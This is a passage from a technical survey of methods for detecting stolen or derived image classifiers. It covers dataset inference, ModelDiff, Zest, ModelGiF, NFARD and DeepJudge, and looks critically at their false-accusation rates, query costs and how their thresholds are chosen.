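| Fine-tuned copy | 1.84 | $10^{-27}$ | 1.42 | $10^{-10}$ |
| New architecture trained on the owner's data | 1.40 | $10^{-10}$ | 1.47 | $10^{-14}$ |
| Distilled using the owner's data | 0.78 | $10^{-5}$ | 1.10 | $10^{-5}$ |
| Extracted through probabilities | 1.05 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.18 | $10^{-1}$ |
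| Extracted through labels | 1.01 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.11 | $10^{-1}$ |
| Distilled using only synthetic images | 0.41 | $10^{-2}$ | 0.41 | $10^{-2}$ |
| Independent control model | −0.40 | 0.68 | −1.79 | 1 |

Ten images were not enough to detect the extracted models on CIFAR-100. With more images, the p-values fell, and Maini and colleagues conclude that an owner can show theft with more than 99% confidence by revealing 50 training images.

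That figure means a p-value below 0.01, not a 99% probability that the suspect model is stolen. The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the suspect model treats the private and public images alike. If an honest rival's model treats them differently for a reason other than theft, the 1% limit on false accusations no longer applies.

### Independent models that the test flags

Two groups found that dataset inference can wrongly flag independently trained models as stolen. In *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) split the CIFAR-10 training images in half, then trained a ResNet on one half and a VGG, a different architecture, on the other. Dataset inference classified each model as stolen from the other, with p-values of $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$. It also flagged a VGG trained on a noisy version of its half, with a p-value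 of $10^{-4}$. Li, Zhu and colleagues were proposing a rival method, but these results were plainly wrong because the models shared neither images nor architecture.

In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment with the original code, changing only how they divided the data. The owner's model and the independent model each trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the public images came from the official test set. The table shows averages over five runs, with ten private images per test.

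| Suspect model | Gap, CIFAR-10 | p-value | Gap, CIFAR-100 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's model itself | 1.62 | $10^{-18}$ | 1.80 | $10^{-30}$ |
| Independent, trained on the other half | 1.14 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.32 | $10^{-2}$ |
| Independent, trained on the public images | −0.29 | 0.46 | −0.37 | 0.67 |

The last row reproduces the control model of Maini and colleagues, which was trained on the same images that served as public examples. Szyller and colleagues identify this overlap as a source of bias. By the method's own logic, the public images should lie unusually far from such a model's boundary. This pushes the gap below zero and makes a false accusation nearly impossible. An honest rival would normally have trained its model on neither set, as in the second row.

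Revealing more private images strengthened the false accusation. If the gap had been due to chance, more data would have shrunk it towards zero, so the independent model must have systematically treated the two sets of images differently.

The papers' explanations don't fully account for this. Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data learn similar features. That would explain why the independent model resembles the owner's, but not why it favours the owner's training images over test images, since it was trained on neither. If both sets came from the same distribution, they should have given similar results on average. A mismatch between CIFAR's training and test images, or in how the code processed them, would explain the result better. Szyller and colleagues gave the regressor more data and more layers, but neither change removed the false accusations, as one would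 expect if the problem lay in the images rather than the regressor.

They also offer two mathematical arguments. For the linear classifier, they calculate the false accusation rate when the owner uses $n$ private examples and puts the threshold halfway between the two expected gaps:

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{nD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $m = 50{,}000$ and $D = 900$, as above, 50 examples give a rate of 37%. Szyller and colleagues argue that $D$ has to be much smaller when the class signal is weak, because the noise would otherwise ruin the classifier's accuracy. With $D = 10$, even 10,000 examples give a rate of 31%. But this calculation shows a lack of evidence rather than a bias towards guilt. An owner could use a stricter threshold and accuse fewer honest rivals, at the price of missing more thieves.

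The second argument covers neural networks. Szyller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least one half, two networks with the same structure and training distribution have average margins (the correct class's score minus the next highest score) that differ by no more than a small amount. They conclude that the test must produce false accusations. Similar margins do make the two networks hard to tell apart, but the test might then clear both, so the experiments are stronger evidence than this proof.

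In Maini and colleagues' own paper, however, the test did not flag a model trained on extra house-number images that did not overlap with the owner's ($p = 0.31$). The dataset provides these extra images separately from its training and test images, so they may have differed somewhat from the owner's. Still, the result suggests that false accusations depend on the datasets and are not inevitable.

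### What the comparison images have to be like

The closest thing to a reply is *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), a paper on language models that shares authors with the original paper. It requires the comparison data to be strictly private and to follow the same distribution as the suspected training data. It also checks for false accusations by comparing two sets of 500 texts that the model never trained on. A sound test should find no difference between them.

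Even small mismatches between the private and comparison data can invalidate the test. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) applied dataset inference to blog posts and found many false accusations, because different posts use different words. It also notes that a dishonest accuser could exploit this by choosing unsuitable comparison data. With images, an owner could pick public photographs that are harder to classify than the private ones. The private images would then lie farther from nearly any competent model's boundary.

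The same paper proposes generating artificial comparison texts when no suitable real ones exist. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that this worked poorly for small datasets such as benchmarks. A classifier could often tell the real texts from the artificial ones without using the suspect model, and the procedure was correct in only 12 of 32 cases. Most errors were failures to detect data the model had trained on.

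An owner can avoid the problem by setting aside a random part of their private images before training, and never training on it or publishing it. The two sets then differ only by chance, so a model trained on neither should place them at similar distances from its boundary on average. An owner who has already trained on all their images has to find comparable ones elsewhere, and should first run the test on several independent control models trained on neither set.

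### Missed copies and the cost of testing

Dataset inference can also miss theft. Szyller and colleagues gave a simulated thief the owner's entire training set and the same architecture, which should be the easiest case to detect. The thief used adversarial training to make the label less likely to change when pixels were altered by up to about 0.04 each. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 1.59 to 0.12, with a p-value of 0.15, so the test was inconclusive. Taking up to 200 steps in each random direction instead of 50 did not help.

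This lowered the accuracy of the thief's model from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. Szyller and colleagues expect better training methods to reduce the drop in accuracy. They did not test a thief who has only a copied model file and may lack the data to train it adversarially.

Blind Walk also requires many queries. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *VeriDIP*, criticise it for needing 1,500 per image, while Maini and colleagues report fewer than 30,000 for 100 images, or fewer than 300 each. Both figures could be right if the first is a maximum, since 30 directions with 50 steps each make 1,500 queries. Maini and colleagues found that ten directions were usually enough, which would cut the number of queries to about a third. But long series of slightly altered images may still alert the service's operator, who can refuse to answer or return random labels.

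Each test also reveals private training images to the suspected thief, which may be unacceptable for a hospital or an insurer. Hu and colleagues reduce both problems by replacing the boundary distances with membership inference on the training examples that influence the model most. Their method identified all the stolen models in two image tasks while revealing fewer than five training images. It needs many extra models to find the influential examples. Like dataset inference, it also finds less evidence when the owner's model generalises well, because such a model responds to training and new examples almost alike.

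### Using the data is different from copying the model

*SoK* (2024) surveys ways to check whether a model was trained on a given dataset, including a family of tests based on boundary distance. Dataset inference addresses this question, while the lineage closeness score addresses whether one model came from another. The two questions can have different answers.

| What the rival did | Used the owner's model? | Used the owner's data? | Expected to flag it |
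|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned a leaked copy | Yes | Indirectly | Both methods |
| Extracted the model with other images | Yes | Indirectly | Either, but on weaker evidence |
| Stole the data and trained a new network | No | Yes | Dataset inference |
| Trained a new network on the same public data | No | Yes, but legitimately | Dataset inference |
| Collected similar data independently | No | No | Neither |

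The fourth row describes an experiment by Maini and colleagues. They treated one public ImageNet classifier as the owner's model and tested two others, AlexNet and Inception V3, which other researchers had trained separately on the same images. Dataset inference flagged both using ten images, with p-values of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-5}$. Maini and colleagues count this as a success because both models were trained on the same data as the owner's. But both results would be false positives for an owner who wants to know whether someone copied their classifier.

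Dataset inference therefore needs training data that nobody else could lawfully have, which rules out any classifier trained only on a public collection. Even partial overlap can be a problem, since in the experiment with house numbers, the test flagged a rival whose training set included 30% of the owner's images (p = 0.008). Szyller and colleagues point out that two firms may buy data from the same vendor, so an owner would have to show that the rival could not have obtained the images that way.

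## Comparing how two models behave around the same inputs

A tester can learn about a model's decision function without finding its boundary. The tester changes an input in a fixed way and records how much the model's scores move. If the same changes cause large score shifts in both the owner's model and the suspect model, their decision functions probably have similar shapes near that input.

Two models can give the same output for an input but respond differently when that input is changed. Suppose both label a photograph "cat" with a probability of 0.9, but one relies on the cat's ears and the other on the sofa behind it. Detecting this difference requires comparing their outputs on an altered photograph, such as one with the sofa hidden.

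### ModelDiff and decision distance vectors

Li and colleagues pair each ordinary image with an adversarial version, which tests the particular flaws of the owner's model that ordinary images seldom expose.

For each pair $(x_i, x_i')$, ModelDiff measures how far a model's output moves, using the cosine distance between its two lists of scores:

$$v_i = 1 - \frac{f(x_i)\cdot f(x_i')}{\lVert f(x_i)\rVert\,\lVert f(x_i')\rVert}$$

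The values for all pairs form the model's decision distance vector. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

Suppose the owner's model outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for an ordinary image and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for its adversarial version. The cosine distance between the two outputs is $1 - 0.17/0.66$, or about 0.74. Here are invented values for three pairs.

| Model | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Similarity to the owner's model |
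|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.998 |
| Independent model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The copy's output changes a little less than the original's for every alteration, but in nearly the same proportions. The independent model's output hardly changes for the first alteration and changes most for the second. Like SAC, this method compares each output only with another output of the same model, so it works even if the two models have different classes.

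Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the distances, so an independent model whose distances were a tenth of the owner's on every pair would score exactly 1. It also gives unrelated vectors scores well above zero, because the distances are never negative. For two long vectors of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the similarity would be about $(1/2)^2 / (1/3) = 0.75$.

To make the adversarial images, ModelDiff maximises the average distance between the outputs for each image and its adversarial version, plus half the average distance between the outputs for different adversarial images. The second term keeps the adversarial images from all producing the same output. The owner normally uses gradients to maximise this sum. If neither model provides gradients, an algorithm alters randomly chosen pixels and keeps the alterations that increase the sum.

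### ModelDiff's results

Li and colleagues' benchmark, ModelReuse, contains 114 models. Two are public ImageNet networks, a ResNet18 and a MobileNetV2. The researchers derived 84 more by adapting these two to recognise flowers or dogs and then, in most cases, pruning, quantizing, distilling or extracting the result. They made the remaining 28 from networks they trained from scratch.

The benchmark has 144 related pairs. In 84 of them, a model is paired with the model it was directly derived from, and in the other 60, with the ImageNet network two steps back. For each related pair, Li and colleagues made 71 comparison pairs by replacing one of the two models with an unrelated one. ModelDiff had to give the related pair a higher score than all 71 comparison pairs.

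ModelDiff succeeded for 132 of the 144 pairs, or 91.7%. The 12 failures were all 12 extracted models. The overall figure therefore depends on the share of extracted models in the benchmark, and would have been 50% if they had made up half of the pairs and performance on each type of model had stayed the same. ModelDiff recognised all the distilled models, but those kept the original's architecture and were trained on its internal features, whereas the extracted models had a different architecture and learned only from its outputs.

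Li and colleagues also compared plain labels on the same images. That test applied only to the 72 pairs with matching classes, and it got 53 right. ModelDiff got 60 of those 72 right, so most of its advantage came from comparing models with different classes.

The benchmark omits one of the hardest cases, a second ResNet18 trained separately on ImageNet. The results therefore don't show whether ModelDiff can distinguish between models derived from a public network and an independent model with the same architecture and training data.

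In further experiments on the 84 direct pairs, Li and colleagues found that correctness depended on the images used. It fell by a quarter when they stopped selecting for varied outputs, and it also fell when they started from random noise. Starting from photographs in an unrelated dataset worked well. When they had no gradients for either model, correctness reached 70% to 80% after 20,000 to 60,000 random alterations, which took one to three hours, and then declined. By then the images had also started to fool unrelated models, as IPGuard's points do when the margin is too large.

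Li and colleagues then looked for models in 20,000 popular Android apps. They found TFLite models in 149 apps and compared the 35 models that accepted images of the right size with the public MobileNetV2. Models with "MobileNet" in their file names had decision distance vectors closer to MobileNetV2's. This shows that ModelDiff can run on models in real apps, but the file names are weak evidence that a model was derived from MobileNetV2, because "MobileNet" is the name of an architecture and a developer who trained one from scratch could use the same name.

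### Zest and hidden patches

*A Zest of LIME* describes Zest, a distance between two models. Zest uses LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains an individual prediction by estimating how much each part of an image contributes to it. Zest computes these estimates for many images on both models and compares them.

The tester first selects reference images from the training set and divides each into segments, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. According to Sun and colleagues, an algorithm called Quickshift does the dividing. The tester then makes many copies of the image with random segments hidden and sends them all to the model. Let $z_s$ be 1 if segment $s$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. For each class $c$, the tester finds the weights that best fit

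$$f_c(z) \approx b_c + \sum_s w_{c,s}\, z_s$$

A large positive weight means the segment raises the score for that class. The tester joins the weights for all segments, classes and images into one list, the model's signature. The Zest distance is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between two signatures. The segments depend only on the image, so the weights of two models correspond even if their architectures differ.

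Suppose a cat photograph has three segments: the head, the body and the background. The owner's model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. This falls by 0.4 when the head is hidden and by 0.3 when the body is hidden, and it doesn't change when the background is hidden. If these effects are additive, the segment weights are (0.4, 0.3, 0). A copy with weights (0.38, 0.32, 0.02) has a cosine distance of 0.002 from the owner's model. An independent model that relies mostly on the background, with weights (0.1, 0.2, 0.4), has a distance of 0.56.

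Zest can distinguish two models using an image that both label correctly, if they rely on different parts of the image. Its results therefore depend less on which images the tester chooses.

Zest signatures still depend on the choice of reference images, because every altered image is a version of one of them. If the reference set contains only birds against a clear sky, any good model will rely on the bird, and the signatures will be similar. *Bad Citrus* (Severi, Pearce and Oprea, 2022) computed Zest distances between 13 separately published CIFAR-10 classifiers using 128, 64 and 32 reference images. The order of the models by distance was much the same with 128 and 64 images but changed more with 32. The linear fit is also only an approximation. If a model recognises a cat from either the head or the body alone, hiding one has little effect but hiding both has a large one, which additive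 weights can't express.

### Zest as a test for theft

*A Zest of LIME* uses the distance to detect stolen models and to check whether a model has forgotten some of its training data. Under the rule in the accompanying code, *Zest-Model-Distance*, a tester first trains at least five pairs of unrelated models with the same architectures and data as the owner's model and the suspect model. The tester then divides the distance between the owner's model and the suspect model by the average distance within those pairs. A ratio below 1 counts as evidence that the two models are related.

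Matching the architecture and data is sensible, but a cutoff of 1 is far too high to support an accusation. The ratio is defined so that unrelated pairs average 1. If their distances are spread evenly around that average, about half of these pairs will fall below 1, and the rule will misclassify them as related. An owner needs a lower cutoff, based on how much the distances between unrelated models vary.

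Zest is sensitive to small differences in behaviour. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) uses it to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the image sets off. The experiment simulated 16 servers that each continued training the same half-trained network for 2,000 steps. Eight trained it honestly and eight planted backdoors. The Zest distances between honestly trained models fell in a narrow range, while distances involving a backdoored model were spread over a wide one.

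All 16 models came from the same half-trained network, and the distances between the clean ones were small, as an owner would hope to find between a model and its lightly modified copy. The backdoored models were farther away, even though they came from the same network and Jia and colleagues had kept their accuracy on ordinary images close to that of the clean models. A copier who trains additional behaviour into a stolen model might therefore increase its Zest distance without making it noticeably less accurate.

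The main drawback is the number of queries. By default, Zest uses 128 reference images with 1,000 altered versions of each, or 128,000 queries. Godinot and colleagues put the requirement at 1,000 to 128,000. The fit limits how far this can be cut, since an image with 20 segments has 21 unknowns per class, counting $b_c$, and needs at least 21 altered versions to determine them. At that minimum, 1,000 queries cover 47 images and 100 queries cover four. When Godinot and colleagues gave Zest only 100 queries, it still flagged every fine-tuned copy but only 38% of models extracted through labels.

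### ModelGiF and fields of gradients

*ModelGiF* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2023) argues that earlier methods capture a model's behaviour at too few points. It borrows the idea of a field from physics. Just as a magnetic field assigns an arrow to every point in space, a model's gradient field assigns one to every possible input. The arrow is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the pixels, so it points in the direction that increases the output fastest.

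This kind of gradient requires a single-number output, so for a classifier, Song and colleagues use the length of the list of scores, $M(x) = \lVert f(x) \rVert$. If the scores are probabilities, this length measures confidence. With three classes, it is 1 when one class has all the probability and 0.58 when all three are equal. The gradient field shows which changes to an image make the model more or less confident. It doesn't show which class the model is confident about, even though the class on the other side of a decision boundary is often highly specific to one model.

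Nobody can compute the field at every input, so ModelGiF samples it along straight lines. Each line runs from an all-zero image $x_0$ to a reference image $x_1$. The tester adds up the gradients along the way:

$$g(t) = \int_0^t \nabla M\big(x_0 + \alpha(x_1 - x_0)\big)\, d\alpha$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the running total $g(t)$ traces a curve. The distance between models $f$ and $h$ is the cosine distance between their curves, accumulated over each line and summed over $K$ reference images:

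$$d(f,h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \int_0^1 \Big(1 - \cos\big(g_f^k(t),\, g_h^k(t)\big)\Big)\, dt$$

In practice, the tester replaces both integrals with sums over evenly spaced points.

For example, an image might have only two pixels, with the line divided into two halves. The owner's model has the gradient (1, 0) on the first half and (1, 1) on the second. The suspect model's gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Halfway along, both running totals are (0.5, 0), so the cosine distance is 0. At the end, the totals are (1, 0.5) for the owner's model and (0.5, 0.5) for the suspect model, so the distance is about 0.05. The average distance for this line is about 0.03.

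The curve also determines the change in the output. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the dot product of $g(t)$ with $x_1 - x_0$ equals the change in $M$ between the start of the line and the point at $t$. ModelDiff records only the size of a change in output, while ModelGiF also records how much each pixel contributed to it.

Song and colleagues tested ModelGiF on models built using the experimental settings of Guan and colleagues, who developed SAC. ModelGiF had an AUC of 1.00 for every kind of derived model on both CIFAR images and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, including models extracted through labels and then adversarially trained. For those models, SAC had AUCs of 0.92 and 0.91, and IPGuard had 0.54 and 0.65.

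ModelGiF used more information in this comparison than SAC, which uses outputs, or IPGuard, which uses labels. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is not large or challenging enough for a thorough comparison.

### Access and queries

| Method | What it records for each reference image | Access to the suspect model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff | One number: how far the output moves | Scores | About 100 queries |
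| Zest | One weight per segment and class | Scores | 1,000 to 128,000 queries |
| ModelGiF | One running total per pixel at each step along a line | Gradients | One gradient per step on each line |

ModelDiff needs the fewest queries of the three, but it reduces each pair of outputs to one number, so two models whose outputs shift equally far towards different classes can get the same value. Zest keeps the classes separate and shows which parts of the image matter, but it needs many more queries. ModelGiF gives the finest detail within the image but requires the most access to the model, because it uses gradients. A tester could estimate gradients from scores by changing one pixel value at a time, but a CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so 100 images with ten steps per line would take about three million queries. ModelGiF is therefore practical mainly when the suspect model's weights are public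 or when a court orders its owner to provide access.

None of the three is well suited to label-only access. In ModelDiff, each distance would become 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. If all $n$ adversarial images change the owner's model's label and $m$ of them also change the suspect model's, the similarity is $\sqrt{m/n}$, or 0.8 when 64 of 100 images work on both. This only measures how many adversarial examples transfer, and many transfer between unrelated models. Severi and colleagues consider LIME inapplicable when a service returns only labels. A tester could still fit the linear model to zeros and ones, but if hiding parts of an image never changed its label, all its weights would be zero. Gradients don't help either, because a label stays constant until it suddenly changes.

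### Why independent models can score as similar

Models trained to recognise the same objects tend to react to the same parts of an image, whoever trained them, and sharing an architecture adds to the resemblance. Severi and colleagues compared ten CIFAR-10 classifiers from three families of architecture and found that the nearest neighbour by Zest distance was in the same family for nine of them. All ten nearest-neighbour distances were between about 0.13 and 0.16. This effect of architecture is another reason to include the owner's architecture among the control models. However, when the researchers compared signatures by the largest difference between any two weights instead of the cosine, the nearest neighbour of each of the three ResNets was a DenseNet.

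Shared training data has an effect of its own, which Song and colleagues measured while studying machine unlearning, the removal of particular examples' influence from a trained model. They started with a reference classifier trained on a full CIFAR dataset and compared three others with it:

- One came from the reference classifier by further training meant to erase 128 images.
- Another was trained independently on the full dataset from a different random start.
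- The last was trained from scratch without the 128 images.

The 128 images served as the reference points for ModelGiF. The classifier derived from the original was the closest to it at first, but drifted away as the erasing continued. Next came the independent classifier trained on the full dataset, and the one trained without the 128 images was the farthest away. These two independent classifiers shared no weights with the original, and their training sets differed by only 128 images out of 50,000. Training on the reference images was enough to make an independent model look more like the owner's. An owner whose training data is public can reduce this effect by taking the reference images from data that neither party trained on.

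Godinot and colleagues found that ModelDiff and SAC became less accurate when the budget rose from 100 to 400 queries. They suspect that with more inputs, similarity scores rise for both derived and independent models, which narrows the gap between the two groups. A likely cause is that most competent models react to the additional inputs in the same way. Random reactions alone would not raise the scores, since their similarity stays near 0.75 however many pairs the tester adds.

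## Turning a distance into a verdict

A similarity score or distance means little until a tester compares it with those of control models, as in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model. The tester uses independent models to see how close two classifiers can be without copying, and models derived from the original to see how far a copy can drift.

Most tests measure how far the control models and the suspect model are from the owner's model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measure from the suspect model instead. They send the same random prompts to all the models and count how often each one continues a prompt with the same token as the suspect model. They flag the suspect model only if the owner's model agrees with it significantly more often than every control model does. A suspect model that resembles all competent models therefore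 isn't flagged for that reason alone. Nikolić and colleagues reject any universal cut-off, such as 10% or 20% of matching tokens, because the matching rate of a true copy depends on how heavily the copier fine-tuned it.

### Fixed cut-offs

Many tests still use a fixed cut-off, like the 0.35 that Tang and colleagues chose for their lineage closeness score. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways for a judge to set a cut-off for a matching rate: use the highest rate among independent control models, the lowest rate among derived models, or an average over both kinds. The three choices gave very different cut-offs for conferrable adversarial examples.

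| Dataset | Highest independent | Average of both kinds | Lowest derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28% | 57.5% | 87% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 14% | 30% | 46% |

On the ImageNet classes, all three cut-offs would flag a suspect model that matches on 50% of the fingerprint, but on CIFAR-10 only the lowest would. A cut-off set for one dataset therefore can't be reused on another, and even on a single dataset the verdict can depend on which control models the judge uses.

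The 87% threshold is also too strict for most real extraction. Liu and colleagues made their derived control models by fine-tuning the owner's model on its own outputs, so these models stayed very close to it. If a thief instead trained a new network on those outputs, it would probably have a lower matching rate and escape detection.

### Looking for an outlier

NFARD, the method of Luan and colleagues, sets a new threshold for each case by checking whether the suspect model is an outlier among independent models. The tester sends the 1,000 ordinary training images about which the owner's model is least confident. For each class, the tester lists the scores a model gives that class over all the images. The distance between two models is the distance between their lists, averaged over the classes. If the suspect model returns only probabilities, the tester takes their logarithms, which magnifies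 differences between small values.

The tester also measures the distance from the owner's model to five independent control models with the same architecture and dataset. Let $M$ be the median of these five distances and the suspect model's own distance $D$, and let IQR be their interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values. The suspect model counts as an outlier if

$$D < M - \alpha \cdot \text{IQR}$$

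where $\alpha$ controls how strict the test is. Luan and colleagues use 0.85 when they have only probabilities and 3.5 when they can see inside the model.

Suppose the control models are at distances 60, 65, 70, 74 and 80, and the suspect model is at 38. The median of the six values is 67.5 and the quartiles are 61.25 and 73, so the IQR is 11.75. With $\alpha = 0.85$, the threshold is $67.5 - 0.85 \times 11.75 \approx 57.5$, so the suspect model is an outlier. With $\alpha = 3.5$, the threshold would be about 26 and it would not be. Moving the farthest control model from 80 to 120 would change neither threshold, which is the advantage of using quartiles instead of the average and standard deviation.

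NFARD applies this rule to both a straight-line distance and a cosine distance. It adds the amounts by which the suspect model's distances fall below their thresholds, multiplying the much smaller cosine amount by 120, and flags the model if the total is positive.

With access to probabilities, NFARD flagged 122 of 126 derived models and none of 60 independent ones. The four it missed were a fine-tuned copy, an extracted model and two models transferred to new tasks. An $\alpha$ of 0.85 nevertheless makes it easy to flag a model. If independent distances followed a normal curve, the threshold would be 1.15 standard deviations below the median, and about one independent model in eight would fall below it on a single distance. Requiring a positive total over two distances lowers that rate unless the distances rise and fall together. A test that falsely accuses nearly 5% of independent models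 would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of clearing all 60.

### Choosing a threshold from both kinds of model

An outlier rule uses only independent control models, so it ignores the distances typical of copies. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) look for hidden backdoors rather than copies, but they also measure a distance between models, and they set their threshold using models with and without backdoors. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority orders a classifier from a training service and suspects that the service has secretly trained it to do something extra, such as label pictures of fruit as "horse".

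The authority first trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models itself, using the recipe it gave the service. It scores a model by its median distance from the clean models, and a high score is suspicious. (In ownership testing, a small distance from the owner's model is suspicious.) The authority then picks the threshold with the highest value of Youden's J:

$$J = \text{share of guilty models flagged} + \text{share of innocent models cleared} - 1$$

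Random guessing gives a J of 0 and perfect separation gives 1.

The same rule can set a threshold for ownership. In the earlier example with 20 independent and 10 derived models, a threshold of 0.63 flagged eight derived models and one independent one, so $J = 0.80 + 0.95 - 1 = 0.75$. A threshold just above 0.71 flagged seven derived models and no independent ones, so $J = 0.70$. The rule therefore favours the lower threshold, despite its false accusation. Lowering the threshold further to 0.58 would flag a ninth derived model, and if this added only one more false accusation, $J$ would rise to 0.80 even though the false accusation rate had doubled to 10%. $J$ weights the two error rates equally, but an owner about to accuse someone would usually want to give false accusations more weight. Berta and colleagues note that the authority can replace $J$ with another measure.

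They also compared five sets of inputs for measuring the distance. The adversarial set consists of altered test images. The authority makes the inverted set by searching for images that the suspect model confidently puts in a class but represents internally very differently from that class's training images. For a model with the fruit backdoor, the inverted images for "horse" looked like fruit. The table gives J for each set.

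| Inputs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | Ten ImageNet classes | Ten ImageNet classes, adversarially trained | 100 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Inverted | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Training images | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random pixels | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | −0.43 |

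Plain test images did at least as well as the inverted ones in every column, and random pixels usually did worst. The differences are often small, since a J of 0.86 means 26 of 28 models were classified correctly and 0.79 means 25 were. Even a perfect result on 28 models is compatible with a true J of about 0.80.

The inverted images did best when the service tried to hide its backdoor by training the model to imitate a clean one on ordinary images. On a mixed set of 50 models, some with hidden backdoors, the inverted images reached a J of 0.72, compared with 0.48 for test images. This advantage may not carry over to ownership testing, because inversion searches for unusual images that the model has been trained to assign to a class, and a stolen model need not have any. More generally, a copier who knows the test inputs can train the copy to avoid detection on them.

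### Combining several measures by vote

DeepJudge, the method of Chen and colleagues, compares two models using several measures, each of which counts as a vote. A tester who can see the models' output probabilities can use two measures. The robustness distance is the difference between the two models' accuracies on adversarial examples made against the owner's model. The Jensen–Shannon distance is how much their probabilities differ on the same examples. A tester who can also see inside the suspect model adds four measures of its neurons and layers.

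The tester sets a separate threshold for each measure by computing a lower bound, at 99% confidence, from the distances of independent control models and multiplying it by 0.9, or by 0.6 for the internal measures. The tester flags the suspect model as a copy if its distance is at or below the threshold on more than half of the available measures.

On CIFAR-10, the thresholds were 0.816 for the robustness distance and 0.537 for the Jensen–Shannon distance. Independent models averaged about 0.92 and 0.61. Of the fine-tuned and pruned copies, those with 60% of their weights pruned were the farthest from the original. They averaged 0.318 and 0.233, both below the thresholds, so each distance counted as a vote that the model was a copy.

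Judging by the published figures, the 99% applies to a bound on the average distance of independent models. Many individual models lie below that average, so the bound doesn't guarantee that 99% of independent models will pass. Most of the protection against flagging them comes from the factor of 0.9, which puts the robustness threshold about four standard deviations below their average. A smaller factor flags fewer models, although Chen and colleagues state the opposite. They also set the thresholds using the same independent models on which they showed that DeepJudge clears independent models, so that result is weak evidence about new ones.

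Voting helps most when the measures make different mistakes. If two measures each wrongly flagged 5% of independent models and their errors were unrelated, both would flag the same independent model only 0.25% of the time. But DeepJudge's two measures use the same adversarial examples, so both will probably flag an independent model that happens to share the weak points of the owner's model. Requiring agreement also misses more copies. If two measures each detected 90% of copies and their errors were unrelated, both would detect only 81%.

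### How control models bias the verdict

As with filtering inputs, the independent control models have to resemble what an honest rival would have built. In a hypothetical case, the tester flags any suspect model that is closer to the owner's model than every control. An honest rival's model, fine-tuned from the same public network as the owner's, is at distance 0.30, and a heavily modified copy is at 0.35.

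| Control models | Closest control model | Honest rival (0.30) | Modified copy (0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other architectures, other data | 0.55 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Same architecture and data, trained from scratch | 0.42 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Same architecture and data, same public network | 0.27 | Cleared | Cleared |

The rival passes the test only when the control models share the public network, and then the copy passes too. No threshold on this distance could flag the copy without also flagging the rival. Poorly matched control models make the test look more powerful than it is.

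Luan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ran NFARD on ModelReuse, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built for ModelDiff. Its independent models were much less accurate than the owner's models, for example 55% against 80%, and so less similar to them. NFARD detected 73 of 84 derived models and falsely flagged three of 28 independent models, compared with none of 60 on its own benchmark. Luan and colleagues blame the independent models, though other differences between the benchmarks may have contributed.

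NFARD's benchmark has a similar gap. Most of its derived models came from classifiers that Luan and colleagues had built on public ImageNet networks, but they trained all 120 independent models from scratch. The zero false accusations therefore don't show whether NFARD would wrongly accuse an honest developer who fine-tuned the same public network as the owner.

The threshold can also be biased in the copier's favour. If one of the supposedly independent control models was derived from the owner's model, the threshold becomes too strict and real copies go undetected. The same happens when a tester bases the threshold on lightly fine-tuned copies but the suspect model was made by extraction.

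A formal significance test doesn't solve this problem. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) criticise threshold rules for having no proven error rate and propose a permutation test. They measure each candidate ancestor's distance from the suspect model on many prompts. For each prompt, they shuffle the distances among the candidates, repeating this 1,000 times to see how close the closest candidate would be by chance. If the real closest candidate is significantly closer than that, they set it aside as a probable ancestor and repeat the test on the rest. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the procedure found both in 96% of cases and selected 2.1 models on average.

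Qiu and colleagues prove that the procedure rarely misses a true ancestor, but their guarantee doesn't limit how often it selects an innocent model. The shuffling tests whether all candidates are equally close to the suspect model, and a candidate trained on similar data may be closer without being an ancestor. More prompts would only make that difference more statistically significant.

### When few suspect models are derived

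Even with well-chosen control models, most flags can be wrong if an owner screens many models. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 classifiers, of which 10 are derived from the owner's model, and the test flags 90% of derived models and 5% of independent ones. On average, it would flag 9 derived models and about 50 independent ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | 9 | 1 | 10 |
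| Independent | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

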